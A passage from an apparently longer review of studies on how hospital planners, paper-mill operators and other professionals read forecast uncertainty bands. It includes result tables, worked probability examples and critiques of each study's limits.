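Rollwagen and colleagues built a prototype that forecasts how much care a hospital ward's patients will need over the next 30 days and how many staff will be unexpectedly absent. A neural network made the central forecasts, but the researchers made the 95% bands by hand to suit their test questions. The study therefore tests how well people read the bands and cannot show whether the bands were trustworthy.

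Sixteen staff members each used three versions. One showed only a forecast line. Another added the band and a note that a wider band meant a more uncertain forecast. A third also compared the previous month's forecasts with what had happened. This third version always came last, and the researchers balanced the order of the other two.

With each version, participants answered questions about the late shifts on 11 days. The table gives their average F1 score, which is 1 if someone names exactly the right days and 0 if they name none of them.

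| Which days have... | Line only | With band | With band and past performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a staffing problem that needs action? | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| the lowest care demand? | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| the most staff absences? | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| the least uncertain demand forecast? | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| the most uncertain absence forecast? | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The band barely impaired people's ability to read the forecast, but most people could not read the band. The near-perfect scores in the top row are weak evidence that people could read the forecast, because the prototype already highlighted the days that needed action.

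When asked for the most or least uncertain day, participants often looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its widest or narrowest point. If the dispatcher's band runs from 95 to 101 MW at 18:00 and from 60 to 75 MW at 04:00, someone making this mistake would call 18:00 more uncertain, although the band is more than twice as wide at 04:00. Some participants also confused the band with the forecast line. The explanatory note did not prevent these errors.

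Participants rated their confidence in their decisions on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.00 with the line alone, 3.94 with the band, and 4.44 with the band and past performance. Only the drop from the line alone to the band was statistically significant. Confidence was not related to how well the planners answered the three questions about reading the forecast that were common to all versions.

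Some drop in confidence could be appropriate, although Rollwagen and colleagues treat it as a drawback. A forecast line without a band doesn't show the uncertainty, so the confidence rating of 5.00 for that version may have been too high. If the band had worked as intended, confidence would have fallen on days with wide bands and stayed high on the others. Participants rated each version once, not each day, so the study can't show whether this happened. Most participants could not identify the widest bands, so confusion is the more likely explanation for the drop.

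Participants also doubted that the band was useful. Of 44 interview excerpts about the uncertainty display, 23 were negative and five were positive. One person asked what they should do with the uncertainty. Another said that a shift planner gains little from learning that the program is uncertain, but that high uncertainty about absences would be a reason to plan spare staff. As with the dispatcher's reserve, the right number of spare nurses depends on costs that the band doesn't show.

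In a second part of the study, participants accepted or rejected six AI suggestions for changing a shift plan, with and without a short reason beside each one. The suggestions had no intervals. Eye-tracking glasses recorded that, with reasons, the median share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 19% to 24%, and the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71% to 64%. People accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions either way. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the reasons reassured people and partly replaced their own checking. Adding a band to a crowded monitoring screen could similarly lead operators to look less at the measurements underneath.

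### At the paper mill

Ljungberg and Kjellberg studied operators who decide when to start bleaching wood pulp before production changes to a brighter grade. The mill has a recipe for this, but it doesn't adjust to current conditions. Operators usually start a little early, since wasting some chemicals is much less serious than bleaching too late.

This habit amounts to choosing a quantile. If each hour of delay costs nine times as much as each hour of unnecessary bleaching, the best time to start is the lower edge of an 80% interval for when bleaching becomes necessary. Forecasting this edge could help operators start later on predictable days and earlier on unpredictable ones.

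The students interviewed six operators and observed a seventh at another mill. Experienced operators relied on their own judgement and adjusted the recipe when necessary, while newer ones followed it or asked colleagues. Operators made larger decisions with the shift leader, and one said it felt safe not to be formally responsible. An experiment in which each person decides alone therefore leaves out much of how a control room works.

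The operator at the other mill said that colleagues there had removed an earlier prediction system because its forecasts were inaccurate. This is one of the few accounts here of what operators did with a forecaster in real use, though it does not cover intervals.

The students evaluated a mock-up with four operators, who had five to more than 30 years of experience. It included a brightness forecast with a blurred band, a confidence figure of 42%, the factors behind the prediction, and a page comparing past forecasts with outcomes. The operators described their thoughts as they explored it, then answered questions.

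Most of the operators took the 42% confidence figure to be the probability that the prediction would match the actual outcome. For a numerical forecast, that reading needs a margin of error, because measured brightness almost never matches a prediction exactly. One operator said the confidence figure meant little without context, and operators wanted to know whether the prediction lay within an acceptable range of the target. A quantile forecaster could address this directly by giving the chance of reaching the target.

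The operators particularly valued the record of past forecasts. One said a poor record would change their decision, and several said the mill's current systems made it hard to review past decisions and their results. But in the earlier interviews, one operator had warned that such a record would give a false sense of security because conditions always change. This concern is reasonable, but showing the conditions behind each past forecast would partly address it.

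Another operator distrusted the data more than the model, because the mill rarely calibrates its sensors. As with the ageing air-quality sensor described earlier, a confidence figure would not reveal that weakness.

The operators' reactions were mostly positive, but four opinions about a mock-up are weak evidence that operators can use an interval. The students had designed the mock-up, and nobody tested whether the operators read the blurred band correctly or made better bleaching decisions with it. The hospital study did test reading, and the results were poor. The thesis builds on an earlier project called EXPLAIN, which also developed uncertainty charts for industrial predictions. Operators had reported difficulty interpreting those charts.

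### Spacecraft, airspace and hospital risks

In the spacecraft experiment, each participant had two sessions with an AI agent called Daphne, which suggested causes for simulated faults. Daphne described the likelihood of each cause in qualitative terms in one session and gave numerical likelihoods with detailed justifications in the other. Both sessions included cases of high and low diagnostic uncertainty.

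Participants did worse when uncertainty was high, and the numerical version with justifications helped most in those cases. This gives some support for showing operators numbers instead of vague words. However, the experiment changed the likelihoods and the justifications together, so it cannot show which helped. Participants also chose among possible causes, whereas a dispatcher has to judge a range of megawatts.

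Professional experience does not seem to make people good at handling probabilities. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, a paper on weather hazards in aviation, cites a study of expert operators in the US airspace system. They knew that weather forecasts were uncertain but misjudged the probabilities, so they did not account for the uncertainty properly in their decisions. The paper therefore argues that software should calculate the overall risk of a route so that people don't have to do it in their heads. For example, if each of four legs has an independent 10% chance of meeting a storm, the overall risk is 34%. A pilot or controller who sees only the separate figures could easily underestimate it.

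In *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz asked healthcare professionals to assess the same scenarios using a standard risk matrix and a chart that represents uncertainty with two-dimensional intervals. The two methods gave systematically different results, especially for estimated probabilities, and the differences varied between occupational groups. The survey shows that an interval format can change professional judgement, but it can't show that the judgement improved, because the scenarios were hypothetical and had no outcomes to compare it with.

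Grid companies are nevertheless moving toward showing operators more information about uncertainty. MISO, which runs the electricity grid across much of the central United States, has listed making risk and uncertainty during the day more visible to operators among its forecasting goals. It cites increasing renewable generation and unprecedented growth in demand.

### Time pressure, practice and training

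None of these experiments compared hurried decisions with unhurried ones, although control room operators often have little time to think. Dutta and colleagues designed their experiment with time-critical work in mind, but they compared different levels of explanation and uncertainty. Operators in a hurry may rely even more on whether a band touches a threshold, since they can check that at a glance, but this is a guess.

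In the hospital study, practice may have helped participants read uncertainty. On the third version, they found 75% of the days with the most uncertain absence forecasts, up from 44% on the earlier version with a band. One participant mentioned feeling a little more confident by the third attempt. But the third version also added past performance, which may explain the improvement instead, and scores on the other uncertainty question fell.

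Job experience gave no clear advantage either. People with more experience of digital tools trusted the system slightly more (a correlation of 0.28), while scheduling experience made no significant difference. Even the 0.28 is doubtful, because with 16 people a correlation has to reach about 0.50 to be statistically significant. The analysis therefore appears to have counted each person's ratings of the study's five versions as separate evidence.

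Training could matter more than these results suggest, because the participants had little of it. The hospital staff watched a video about the prototype that deliberately left out the features under test, so only the short note explained the band. In the wind-forecast experiments with lay people, Fygenson and colleagues withheld the result of each decision to prevent learning, and gave only the total bonus at the end. In the bus experiment described earlier, people saw each result, and their decisions improved with practice. The wind results may therefore better describe how people use an unfamiliar band than how an operator would use one after a year.

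Paper-mill operators said they would rely on a prediction system only after seeing it perform well for some time. That is sensible, but when events are rare, operators have few outcomes to judge by. Suppose a utility has ten high-wind forecasts in a season, and the outcomes are independent. If its 80% intervals cover only 60% of outcomes, there is still a 17% chance that at least eight of the ten will fall inside. If the intervals do cover 80%, there is a 12% chance that no more than six will. One season could therefore mislead an operator about whether to trust the forecasts.

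Shutoffs make it even harder to learn from experience, because after cutting the power, operators can find out how strong the wind was but never learn whether the line would have started a fire.

These studies also did not test professionals on the case that the lay experiments left unresolved, in which the prediction interval stays narrow after the forecaster has failed.
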